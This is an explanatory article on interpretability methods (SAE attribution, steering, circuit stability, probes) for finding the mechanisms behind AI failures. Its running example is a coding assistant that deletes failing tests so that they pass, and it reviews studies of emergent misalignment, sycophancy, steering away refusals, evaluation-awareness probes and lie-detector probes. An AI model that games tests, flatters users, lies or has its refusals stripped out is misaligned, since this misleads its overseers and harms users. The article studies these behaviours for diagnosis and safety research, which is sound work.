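The Python latent makes both completions more likely by the same amount, so its effect cancels when they are compared. The sarcasm latent would strongly favour a deletion if it were active, but it is at its average level on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a gradient alone finds latents that could produce a completion, while attribution also requires them to be active. An engineer explaining a logged failure therefore needs attribution.

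If the loss is the negative logarithm of the completion's probability and the linear estimate holds, the urgency latent's score of 1.0 means that resetting the latent to its average would divide the ratio of the two completions' probabilities by about 2.7.

Because a and ā are the same for both completions, the difference simplifies to

−((g_failing − g_non-failing) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Within a pair, each latent has the same activations on the shared prompt, so subtracting them would have given zero, and the contrast comes entirely from the gradients. The researchers averaged the difference over the prompt's tokens and all pairs, then selected the 100 latents with the highest scores.

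### Testing the selected latents

The researchers tested each of the 100 latents by steering. They suppressed the latent in the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and strengthened it in a well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the health model's new completions. In both studies, many of the latents shifted behaviour in the expected direction. The researchers could link some of the leading latents in the health study to words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

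For comparison, they also selected 100 latents with a method from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). That method runs a misaligned model and a closely related aligned one on the same prompts, then ranks latents by how much their activation differs between the models. Wang and colleagues had found that the latent that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", ranked only tenth by increase in activation. In both of the later studies, the attribution method selected more latents that could change the behaviour, and its latents had a larger effect on average.

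However, one method uses attribution on pairs from a single model, while the other uses activation differences between two models, so the better result may come from attribution rather than from the same-prompt pairs. Calculating attribution differences between completions of different prompts, with the same model and the same number of pairs, would help separate the two explanations. Same-prompt pairs have a clearer practical advantage, because an investigator needs only the failing model. A company whose assistant deletes tests may not have a nearly identical version that doesn't.

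The engineer wants to know whether the failure depends on a given latent. Of the two steering tests, suppressing that latent in the failing model addresses this more directly.

### One latent in two failures

In the two studies, steering with the same latent increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent that either selection method had found. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. The words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activated it most were emotional political commentary. Steering with it made the model write aggressive, often violent rhetoric.

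A latent can cause two different failures, just as smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease. A model inclined to exaggerate, for example, might give outrageous advice to one user and agree far too warmly with another. But the latent may also have a more general effect, making the model less measured and so increasing many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents related to a helpful assistant that became less active after training on bad advice, and links them causally to good behaviour. So a model may misbehave partly because something that usually keeps it in the role of an assistant has weakened, and many different disturbances might weaken it.

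The researchers compared the steering effects with the typical range for random latents, which helps rule out that any push of similar size would have the same effect. The comparison doesn't show that the provocative latent is specific to the two failures. Its effect could also depend partly on the grader, if GPT-5 tends to judge an answer as misaligned because of its violent tone.

If the engineer found such a latent behind the deletions, she could check whether steering with it also makes the assistant invent file names or ignore instructions. She could also build pairs in which both completions repair the code but one is blunt and the other polite. If the latent ranks first there too, it probably has more to do with tone than with deleting tests. Finally, she could set the latent to its average level in the failing session. If the failure rate fell only from 40% to 37%, the latent would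 explain little of this failure, even if steering with it at full strength could produce many deletions.

### Contrasting long answers

Deletions end in a recognisable action, but undesirable validation can be spread over a whole answer. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find the model components responsible for behaviour spread out like this. The method compares contrasting answers, which come from edited prompts rather than one shared prompt. For example, the same question follows "Respond in prose" in one prompt and "Respond in verse" in the other.

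The model first answers both prompts. The researchers then run the prose prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the verse prompt. With that patch in place, they calculate

score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

where each probability covers the complete answer, about 128 tokens. They repeat this for every head, rank the heads by average score, and steer the highest-ranking ones. They don't need to subtract the score without a patch, because it is the same for every head and wouldn't change the ranking.

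The experiments tested the method on three models with between 10.7 and 14 billion parameters, using 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks. The tasks were to make a model refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku the user loves, and answer in verse. A larger model judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it received top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

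| Method of choosing heads | Needs a second prompt? | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Yes | 40% |
| Attribution patching | Yes | 40% |
| Linear probes | Yes | 34% |
| Random choice | No | 27% |
| Setting each head's output to zero | No | 26% |

The averages cover every combination of model, task, steering method, steering strength and number of heads, including many weak settings, so the gaps between methods are more informative than the percentages. The advantage also depended on the steering method. With a supervised method, which learns an adjustment to the heads from examples, at least one version of the researchers' procedure beat probes or random choice in only 44% of comparisons.

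Successful steering also isn't always good evidence of where a behaviour comes from. In the haiku task, steering a random 3% of heads was enough for complete success. On new datasets, the success rate was 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusals and 20–80% for verse.

The patching versions can't work with only two runs of the same prompt, because the patched activation would be identical to the one it replaces. Setting a head to zero needs only one prompt, but it did no better than choosing heads at random. Replacing activations with an average, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did in their estimate, may disturb the model less than zeroing, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not include this in their comparison.

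The engineer can combine the two designs. She takes two completions that the assistant wrote in repeated runs of the original message, one a deletion and the other a repair, then patches in heads from the run on "Please fix the parser". The score shows which heads carry the effect of the edit towards one completion or the other.

### Prompts that supply no pairs

A prompt that always fails or never fails can't provide both a failing and a non-failing completion to compare. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, the engineer will need 10,000 runs on average to get one failing completion.

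These exclusions can remove most of the failures. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave hard math problems to two small reasoning models, then restarted the incorrect solutions from many points, including the beginning. Fewer than half of those solutions were recoverable. For the rest, new attempts almost never reached the right answer, even when the model started over from the beginning, so those problems would supply few pairs or none.

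The prompts that remain may also be unusual. In Larsen's runs at temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of harmful requests received more than one label across five seeds, depending on the model. Across all settings, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Same-prompt pairs from these requests would therefore reveal much more about how models handle copyright than self-harm.

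In the coding log, an especially strong cause may lead to a deletion in every run of a session, so the pairs would come only from sessions in which that cause was weaker or absent. To study the sessions that always fail, the engineer would have to compare them with edited versions or matched controls.

Even where pairs exist, they don't explain why one prompt is riskier than another. Suppose one session fails in 40% of runs and another in 2%. The urgency latent may favour deletion over repair in both, and the pairs alone wouldn't show why the first session fails twenty times as often.

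Other prompts enter the attribution formula only through the average activation, ā. That average works like a control group, so averaging over the wrong prompts can bring back the problem of comparing coding sessions with recipes. Suppose a latent for software testing is 5.0 in the failing session and averages 0 in general text and 4.9 in non-failing coding sessions. If strengthening it by one unit raises the log ratio of deletion to repair by 0.2, its attribution difference is 1.0 with the general average but only 0.02 with the coding average. For the engineer's question, the average should come from sessions in the source population.

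### Length, wording and the text already written

The two completions in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to the failure. A deletion might take 20 tokens, while a repair might take 400 and include new variable names and an explanation at the end. A latent that promotes long explanations could then appear to prevent deletions.

Averaging over many completions of the same prompt helps, for a mathematical reason. The probability of a deletion is the sum of the probabilities of every completion that contains one. It follows that

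gradient of log P(deletion) = average gradient of log P(completion), over completions with a deletion

and the same holds for repairs. Subtracting the two gives the gradient of the log odds of a deletion, whatever its wording. A single pair is therefore a noisy estimate of the quantity the engineer wants, and averaging over more completions reduces the noise. This works only if she samples the completions from the model itself, at the settings she uses to calculate their probabilities. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using the model's own completions, because they want to know what actually caused them. The engineer must also add up the loss over all the tokens of a completion. Dividing by its length would stop a long repair from dominating, but the average would no longer be the gradient of the log odds.

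She could instead record activations while the assistant writes, but those partly reflect what it has already written. The activations after "This test is outdated, so I'll remove it" will differ from those after "The parser mishandles February". Subhnil and colleagues tested how well the text alone predicts whether a solution is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, their probe on the activations ranked the correct one higher about 81% of the time. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, did so 78% of the time for the smaller model and 77% for the larger.

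Making the completions share more text can reduce this problem. Subhnil and colleagues found that some solutions remained recoverable until a particular step, after which new continuations almost never succeeded. The median position of that step was 70% of the way through the solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The engineer can look for such a step in a failing run, treat everything before it as part of the prompt, and sample new continuations from there. The resulting pairs share most of the assistant's reasoning as well as the user's message. But if she starts too late, failure may already be almost certain. In the mathematics problems, the chance of recovery was usually low even just before the decisive step, so few continuations would succeed, and whatever had made failure likely would be in the text that both completions share.

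## How much does the choice of controls change the mechanism found?

The engineer can compare the same 200 failures with random coding sessions, with closely matched repairs or with edited copies. If she finds different SAE latents or a different circuit each time, she has to work out which differences come from the failure and which from her choice of controls. Researchers have measured how much such results vary, mostly in small models and on tasks much simpler than coding.

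### Keeping the cases and changing the controls

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Their steering method starts from target prompts, which involve an unwanted behaviour such as toxic language, and contrast prompts, which don't. These correspond roughly to cases and controls.

1. The method links two SAE latents at successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. Each link is an *edge*.
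2. It takes the share of target prompts in which an edge occurs, subtracts the share of contrast prompts in which it occurs, and keeps the 30 edges with the largest difference.
3. At each layer, it averages the directions of the latents on those edges. Subtracting this average, the steering vector, from the model's activations should make the behaviour rarer.

The researchers kept the target prompts the same and replaced the contrast prompts with Wikipedia articles (WikiText), general web pages (OpenWebText), or a new sample from the original domain. In a separate test, they redrew the target and contrast prompts together. They ran both tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which here meant choosing the multiple-choice answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion.

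They compared circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 30 edges each that share 20 have an index of 20/40, or 0.5. They compared steering vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The last column for each behaviour gives the average fall in the probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer.

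| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edges | Toxicity: cosine | Toxicity: fall | Sycophancy: edges | Sycophancy: cosine | Sycophancy: fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Same domain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| WikiText | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Both groups redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

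With controls from OpenWebText, the toxicity circuit shared almost no edges with the original, but the steering vector was similar and still reduced toxicity. The reduction was smaller, though this may be chance, since it had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across prompts and so a standard error of about 0.03 when averaged over 50 test prompts. The vectors were more stable than the edges because the method averages over many latents. Several latents may respond to insults and point in similar directions, so selecting one instead of another changes the average little.

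For sycophancy, neither WikiText nor OpenWebText worked at all. An invented example shows why. Suppose an edge representing the multiple-choice format occurs in every target prompt, and an edge representing deference to the user occurs in 60% of them. If the contrast prompts are also multiple-choice questions, and deference occurs in 10% of them, the format edge scores 0 and the deference edge scores 50 percentage points. If the contrast prompts are Wikipedia articles, the format edge scores 100 and the deference edge scores 60. Edges for lettered options, survey wording and questions also score close to 100, and together they can fill all 30 places.

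Toxicity doesn't have this problem because the target prompts already contain toxic language, which nearly all ordinary text lacks. Sycophancy is a choice the model makes when it answers, and the prompts differ from encyclopaedia text in ways much more obvious than sycophancy. Deleting a test is also a choice, made in a context full of code, so the engineer should expect her results to depend on the controls much as the sycophancy results did.

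The same-domain controls had the right format but reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues treat as noise in their main results. Chance seems unlikely to explain this, since redrawing both groups preserved the full effect. The fresh draw may have differed from the original controls in some other way, but the paper doesn't explain the result. It also presents the edges only as likely signs of causal influence, so circuits with different edges don't necessarily reflect different causes.

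The researchers chose a much closer contrast for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each harmful request with the same request under a system prompt that made the model comply, and recorded the latents at the first token of the answer. Steering with the resulting circuit reduced refusals from 89% to 0%. A standard method that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones left refusals at 92% at the same nominal strength. Saadatinia and colleagues argue that the standard contrast mostly captures what the requests are about. That is plausible, but the standard method also steered at only one layer. Steering with the circuit also made the text much less natural, raising its median perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) from 13.4 to 35.7. The researchers detected refusals by keywords, so a muddled answer could have counted as compliance.

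### How much a circuit changes by chance

The mechanism found would vary somewhat even if the engineer always chose her controls in the same way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for circuits whose edges connect attention heads and MLPs. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: completing sentences like those about John and Mary, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt. Each example paired a clean prompt with a corrupted one.

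One study made 100 new datasets by drawing from the original examples with replacement, then used each to find a circuit. The average Jaccard index between two of these circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. A dataset drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so it is effectively smaller, which may explain the greater variation. Results also differed widely by model and task. GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time on the verb task, while the instruction-tuned Llama averaged 0.33 on the task about years.

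This variation arises partly because an edge's importance differs from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small individually, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Ranking edges by average effect and keeping only the top few can therefore produce a different circuit after a small change in the data.

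The size of the corruption also mattered. One experiment added random noise to the prompts' tokens at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the components that seemed important changed with the strength. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of around 0.2. A small amount of noise shows which components respond to slight changes in a word, while a large amount shows which ones the model needs when the word is unrecognisable. Similarly, if the engineer first softened "make the tests pass" and then removed it, she might find different components even if both edits prevented deletions.

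Changing the settings of the analysis had a similar effect. On the task about years, two sets of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama. The circuits shared three edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086. The highest possible index for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. Yet the two circuits were about equally accurate, giving a different output from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. The engineer should therefore keep every other setting the same when comparing two sets of controls, including the number of edges or latents.

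Méloux and colleagues also found some stability when they collected 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, though just seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Different circuits for the same task

The Jaccard index measures whether two circuits consist of the same parts. To find out whether they do the same work, researchers measure *faithfulness*, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit preserves on its own. They give the model the clean prompt but hold every connection outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted prompt. A common formula is

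(circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

where each term is a score such as the logit difference. As with the normalised effect of a patch, 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole gap between the two prompts, and 0 means that it reproduces none of it.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about verb agreement, built from several templates (sentence patterns with a few words to fill in). In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. The researchers also developed a better way of scoring edges, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point between the two prompts. When they resampled prompts from one template, this method made circuits at least as stable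 as before, but it couldn't remove the differences between templates.

They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can word the task in endless ways. If so, rewording the controls could change the mechanism the engineer finds, just as it can change the direction a probe learns. The sessions in her log come from many users, so their wording varies far more than it would across a few templates.

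However, two circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and must continue with D. They compared tokens of different frequencies in the training data and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term *phantom specialization* for such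 differences in edges without a difference in mechanism.

To check that their analysis could have detected a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the analysis correctly found that the circuits for the two rules did different things. The analysis may still have missed small differences in the copying task, or differences between token positions.

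A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections are kept during testing. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit. Keeping only the connections that the search had selected lowered measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An engineer who keeps them all could conclude that a circuit explains deletions of every kind when it works mainly because of connections she never identified.

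In other tasks, circuits did fail to transfer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. A pair might compare sentences that have two people with sentences that have three, or active and passive versions of the same sentence. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. For example, the researchers told Qwen2.5 7B what was in each of several boxes and asked about one of them. A circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

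The Jaccard index did not predict well which circuits would transfer. Its median was 0.54 where both circuits transferred, 0.55 where only one did and 0.45 where neither did. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise in the transfer test by resampling the test prompts. That estimate leaves out how much a circuit would change if they found it again from new prompts, so some of the failures to transfer may come from unstable circuits.

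When a circuit found on one kind of input also works on another, but not the reverse, the first mechanism may contain the second. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, found this pattern in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. They hid one amino acid in a repeated segment and had the model fill it in. They used random sequences with exact repeats, natural proteins with exact repeats, and natural proteins with slightly different repeats. The circuit for inexact repeats contained about 17% of the model's components, including most of those in the circuits for exact repeats, and worked on all three kinds of sequence. The circuits for exact repeats contained about 14% of the components and did not fully work on inexact repeats.

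For all three tasks, Pomerants and colleagues built the corrupted sequences by replacing each amino acid in the other copy of the segment with a biologically similar one. Their result therefore shows that a core mechanism can persist when the task changes, but it doesn't show that the mechanism would persist under a different contrast. Similarly, the assistant might always use the same components to decide what to do about a failing test, and use additional ones in long sessions. Circuits from long and short sessions would then share a core but overlap only partly.

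### Finding out why two control sets disagree

Suppose the engineer compares her 200 failures with closely matched repairs and lists the 50 SAE latents that differ most. She then compares the same failures with random coding sessions in which a test failed and the assistant did not delete it, and again lists the top 50. The two lists share 20 latents, so their Jaccard index is 20/80, or 0.25. The lists may differ because of sampling noise, because the two comparisons measure different things, or because the assistant deletes tests through several mechanisms.

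She can measure the noise by keeping the 200 failures, drawing a new set of repairs with the same matching rules and making a new list. If the old and new lists share only 22 latents (an index of 0.28), chance alone could produce about as much disagreement as she found between the two control sets. If they share 40 (0.67), chance is an unlikely explanation. She should redraw both kinds of control several times while keeping the failures the same. Saadatinia and colleagues also redrew the target prompts in their last test, which may explain why the resulting toxicity circuits shared less with the original than the circuit from same-domain controls did.

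Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. The engineer can also keep only the latents that appear in most of her lists. Pomerants and colleagues similarly limited their analysis to 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads, the ones they found consistently in repeated searches. A stable result can still be wrong, as it would be if her controls were the chats about recipes.

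She can check whether the two comparisons measure different things by comparing the control sets with each other. Suppose a latent for Python is on the list only when she uses random sessions. If it is also more active in the matched repairs than in the random sessions, that difference probably comes from matching on programming language, since neither control set contains a deletion. She can confirm this by adding the matching variables one at a time and seeing when the latent drops off the list. She also has to use the same failures in both comparisons, leaving out any that have no acceptable match.

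A latent that contributes to the deletions could also be missing from one of the lists because of overmatching, so the engineer needs to rerun the failing sessions with that latent suppressed. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 15%, and suppressing random latents by a similar amount has no such effect, then the latent does contribute, even though it was on only one list.

If she plans to rely on agreement between control sets, she should choose sets with different weaknesses. Matched repairs may hide the exposure, while random sessions may leave confounding, so a latent that stands out against both is unlikely to do so because of either problem. Two sets of repairs from the same team's projects could agree because they share a bias.

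### Splitting the failures into subtypes

Combining failures with different causes can produce a circuit that seems to explain all of them. Rai and colleagues showed this by looking for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on an equal mix of two tasks, simple addition and the questions about boxes. Circuits they found for each task separately did not work on the other task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
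| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks, and you could not tell from the faithfulness scores that it combined two mechanisms. You could tell from its edges, of which 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither.

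The engineer's failures could be a mixture of this kind. Suppose in 120 sessions the assistant deleted a test it had called outdated, and in the other 80 it deleted one after several failed repair attempts. She suppresses a latent in all 200 sessions. The failure rate falls from 40% to 12% in the first group and from 38% to 37% in the second. The average falls from 39% to 22%, so she might think she had found a partial cause of every deletion.

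Such a mixture can also explain why control sets disagree. If she matches on the number of failed repairs, any latent that tracks repeated failure will be about equally active in the cases and the controls. She will then mostly find latents that distinguish the sessions with the supposedly outdated tests. With random controls, she may find both kinds of latent.

She should divide the failures by something in the log, such as the number of attempted repairs, before she looks at their activations. Each group then needs its own controls. If the assistant deleted a test after five failed attempts, the controls should be cases where it also failed five times but did not delete the test. If suppressing the latents found in one group lowers the failure rate just as much in the other, the two groups probably share a mechanism, even if their lists of latents differ.

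If she sees no obvious division in the log, she can group the failures by what happens inside the model. Rai and colleagues calculated an attribution score for every edge on every prompt, recorded which edges accounted for most of the total, and clustered prompts with similar edges. When they mixed different tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task. They also tried this on the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred. For the variants of the sentences about names, every prompt ended up in a group made up mostly of one variant, and for the box variants between 87% and 99% of prompts did.

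A clustering algorithm will find groups even where none exist, so Rai and colleagues compared the results with random divisions of the same prompts. In four of the seven pairs, the groups had circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random divisions produced a visible boundary in two pairs. For pairs in which at least one circuit had transferred, clustering was not consistently better than random division. Their automatic method of choosing the number of groups within a task created too many, so they gave the algorithm the number themselves, but the engineer wouldn't know the right number.

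Smaller groups also give noisier results, so her lists of latents will probably change more from one set of controls to the next with 80 failures than with 200. To judge whether the two subtypes really differ, she should repeatedly split all 200 failures at random into groups of 120 and 80 and see how often those groups differ as much as the subtypes do.

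## How can a probe be kept from learning the topic instead of the failure?

The engineer can inspect a list of latents one by one, but a probe gives her only one score for each session. Suppose she fits a probe to 200 failing sessions and 200 repairs, and it separates them almost perfectly. If most of the failing sessions involved payment software and most of the repairs didn't, the probe may be detecting payment software instead of the failure.

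### Fitting a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare two common ways of fitting a probe. The simpler one needs only averages. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the failing sessions at some layer, and μ₀ that of the controls. The *difference-in-means* probe is the direction

d = μ₁ − μ₀

and a new session with activation x gets the score d · x.

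The other method is logistic regression, with the activation taking the place of the phrase:

log odds of failure = w · x + b

Here w contains one weight for each number in the activation. A program chooses w and b to make the actual labels as probable as possible. If an activation has more numbers than there are sessions, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on sessions they didn't use to fit it.

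Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen failing session above a randomly chosen control. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. At 0, the probe ranks every control above every failure.

### How the topic gets into the direction

Suppose each activation is a sum of several parts. Every session has a part c, sessions heading for a deletion also have a part f, and sessions about payments have a part t. The rest is random variation, which averages out. If a share p of the failing sessions and a share q of the controls involve payments, then

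μ₁ = c + f + pt

μ₀ = c + qt

d = f + (p − q)t

The subtraction removes c, but it removes the topic only if payments are equally common in both groups. Any other property that differs between the groups, such as length or programming language, adds a term of the same kind.

The topic can easily outweigh the failure. Let f be (1, 0) and t be (0, 3), with payments in 80% of the failing sessions and 20% of the controls. Then d is (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 3), or (1, 1.8). Ignoring c, a payment session that ended in a repair scores 1.8 × 3 = 5.4, while a deletion in a game scores 1. Logistic regression does better because it accounts for how much sessions vary within each group. If each number also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, logistic regression reduces the second weight from 1.8 to roughly 0.7. The repair still scores higher than the deletion, at about 2.1 compared with about 1.

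Within a matched pair, the difference is

x(case) − x(control) = f + t(case) − t(control) + random variation

so the topic cancels if both sessions involve payments. Averaging these differences over all pairs gives exactly the same d as subtracting the group averages. The engineer therefore gains nothing for this probe by pairing up sessions she has already chosen. She gains by choosing controls that share the topic in the first place.

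Bajwa and Poesio write that subtracting one activation in a pair from the other cancels whatever the two prompts share and isolates the behaviour. This holds only if the prompts differ only in the behaviour and the topic adds the same amount to both activations. If the model represents an upcoming deletion differently in payment code than in a game, matching on topic won't remove that difference.

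### One concept, 36 directions

Researchers can match their tasks perfectly and still leave the wording around them unmatched. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model represents that it is being tested. Such probes usually compare prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six introductions of each kind, put identical tasks after them, and paired each test introduction with each ordinary-use one. This gave 36 probe directions for each model, which Noël scored on 400 other prompts labelled as tests or ordinary use.

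Two published studies have conflicting results on whether such scores rise or fall as models get larger. Noël obtained both a rise and a fall from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The next three comparisons use the same test announcement, which tells the model that supervisors are monitoring it.

| Description of ordinary use | Correlation between score and model size |
| --- | --- |
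| An agent partway through a live task | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | −0.82 |

Four models are very few for a correlation. But when Noël split the 400 scoring prompts into random halves, the 36 trends from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other, so the trends depend heavily on the introductions. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

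The directions were stable as long as the introductions stayed the same. Two directions built from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs of introductions had an average cosine of 0.37. Even one task gave nearly the same direction as the full set, so adding more tasks would have made little difference. Noël estimates that researchers would need about nine pairs of introductions to rank models reliably, assuming that the models really differ as much as the published scores do.

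This gives the engineer another reason to try several replacements for "Make the tests pass" in her edited counterparts. If she uses only one, the direction she finds may be very stable but still partly represent that replacement.

Noël also asked how well a direction with no consistent meaning would score. An earlier study by Manek had built its directions from 204 pairs of prompts. Noël randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the test:

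d = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for pair i, and each sᵢ is randomly 1 or −1. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and the prompt format. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211. The random directions averaged 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with another, and Manek's released code contains both formats without recording which one produced the published scores.

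This happens partly because researchers score a direction by how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. The 400 prompts are also very easy to separate. The "test" prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993. The two groups were not matched for format, and many directions in a model's activations will pick up a difference that large.

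### Lie detectors that follow instructions

Probes for lying often learn from examples in which true and false answers come after different instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They kept questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly. A probe could separate these answers perfectly just by recognising the system prompt, so the researchers also tested the probes with both answers placed after the character's prompt.

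Another test separated truth from compliance with instructions. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct answer "(13)" above the wrong answer "[11]", even though only "[11]" used the requested format. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Answers after different prompts | Answers after the same prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
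| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it had just lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, some after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The training examples for the first two probes were not matched on the instruction to be honest or deceptive. Both probes fell below chance once the system prompt no longer indicated the correct label. Reliance on the prompt may not fully explain this drop, because a true answer after the flat-earther prompt is also out of character and less probable.

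The third probe was trained on pairs with identical prompts and performed well when both answers followed the character's prompt. But it ranked nearly all the answers in the last test the wrong way round. Although the prompts matched, truth probably still went together with following the prompt in the training data, because the honest answers repeated information from the system prompt and the dishonest ones contradicted it.

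Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fourth probe. Its training data included questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the true answer was not always the compliant one. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, and its success with the 15 characters is better evidence. Some confounders probably remain undiscovered. In Gemma 4, the probe that uses a question about lying did almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

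Deception probes can also react to harmless falsehoods. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) tested two existing probes on honest examples that looked deceptive. In these, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating a deceptive line from a script. The probes often flagged these examples as deception. Their training data had apparently not separated the intention to deceive from the false statements and role-play that often accompany it.

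### When two labels never differ

If a property is present in every failing prompt and absent from every non-failing one, no fitting method can show whether the probe detects that property or the failure. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully if an ally asks and reverse if a rival asks.

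Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game, then fitted a probe for the true value using only conversations with allies, where the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same. The probe could have learned either, because the required answer was left unmatched. In conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the true value, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. An investigator who checked only the true value might mistake the low score for evidence that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

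A probe fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations, which shows that the value was still readable. This probe also had about twice as many training examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

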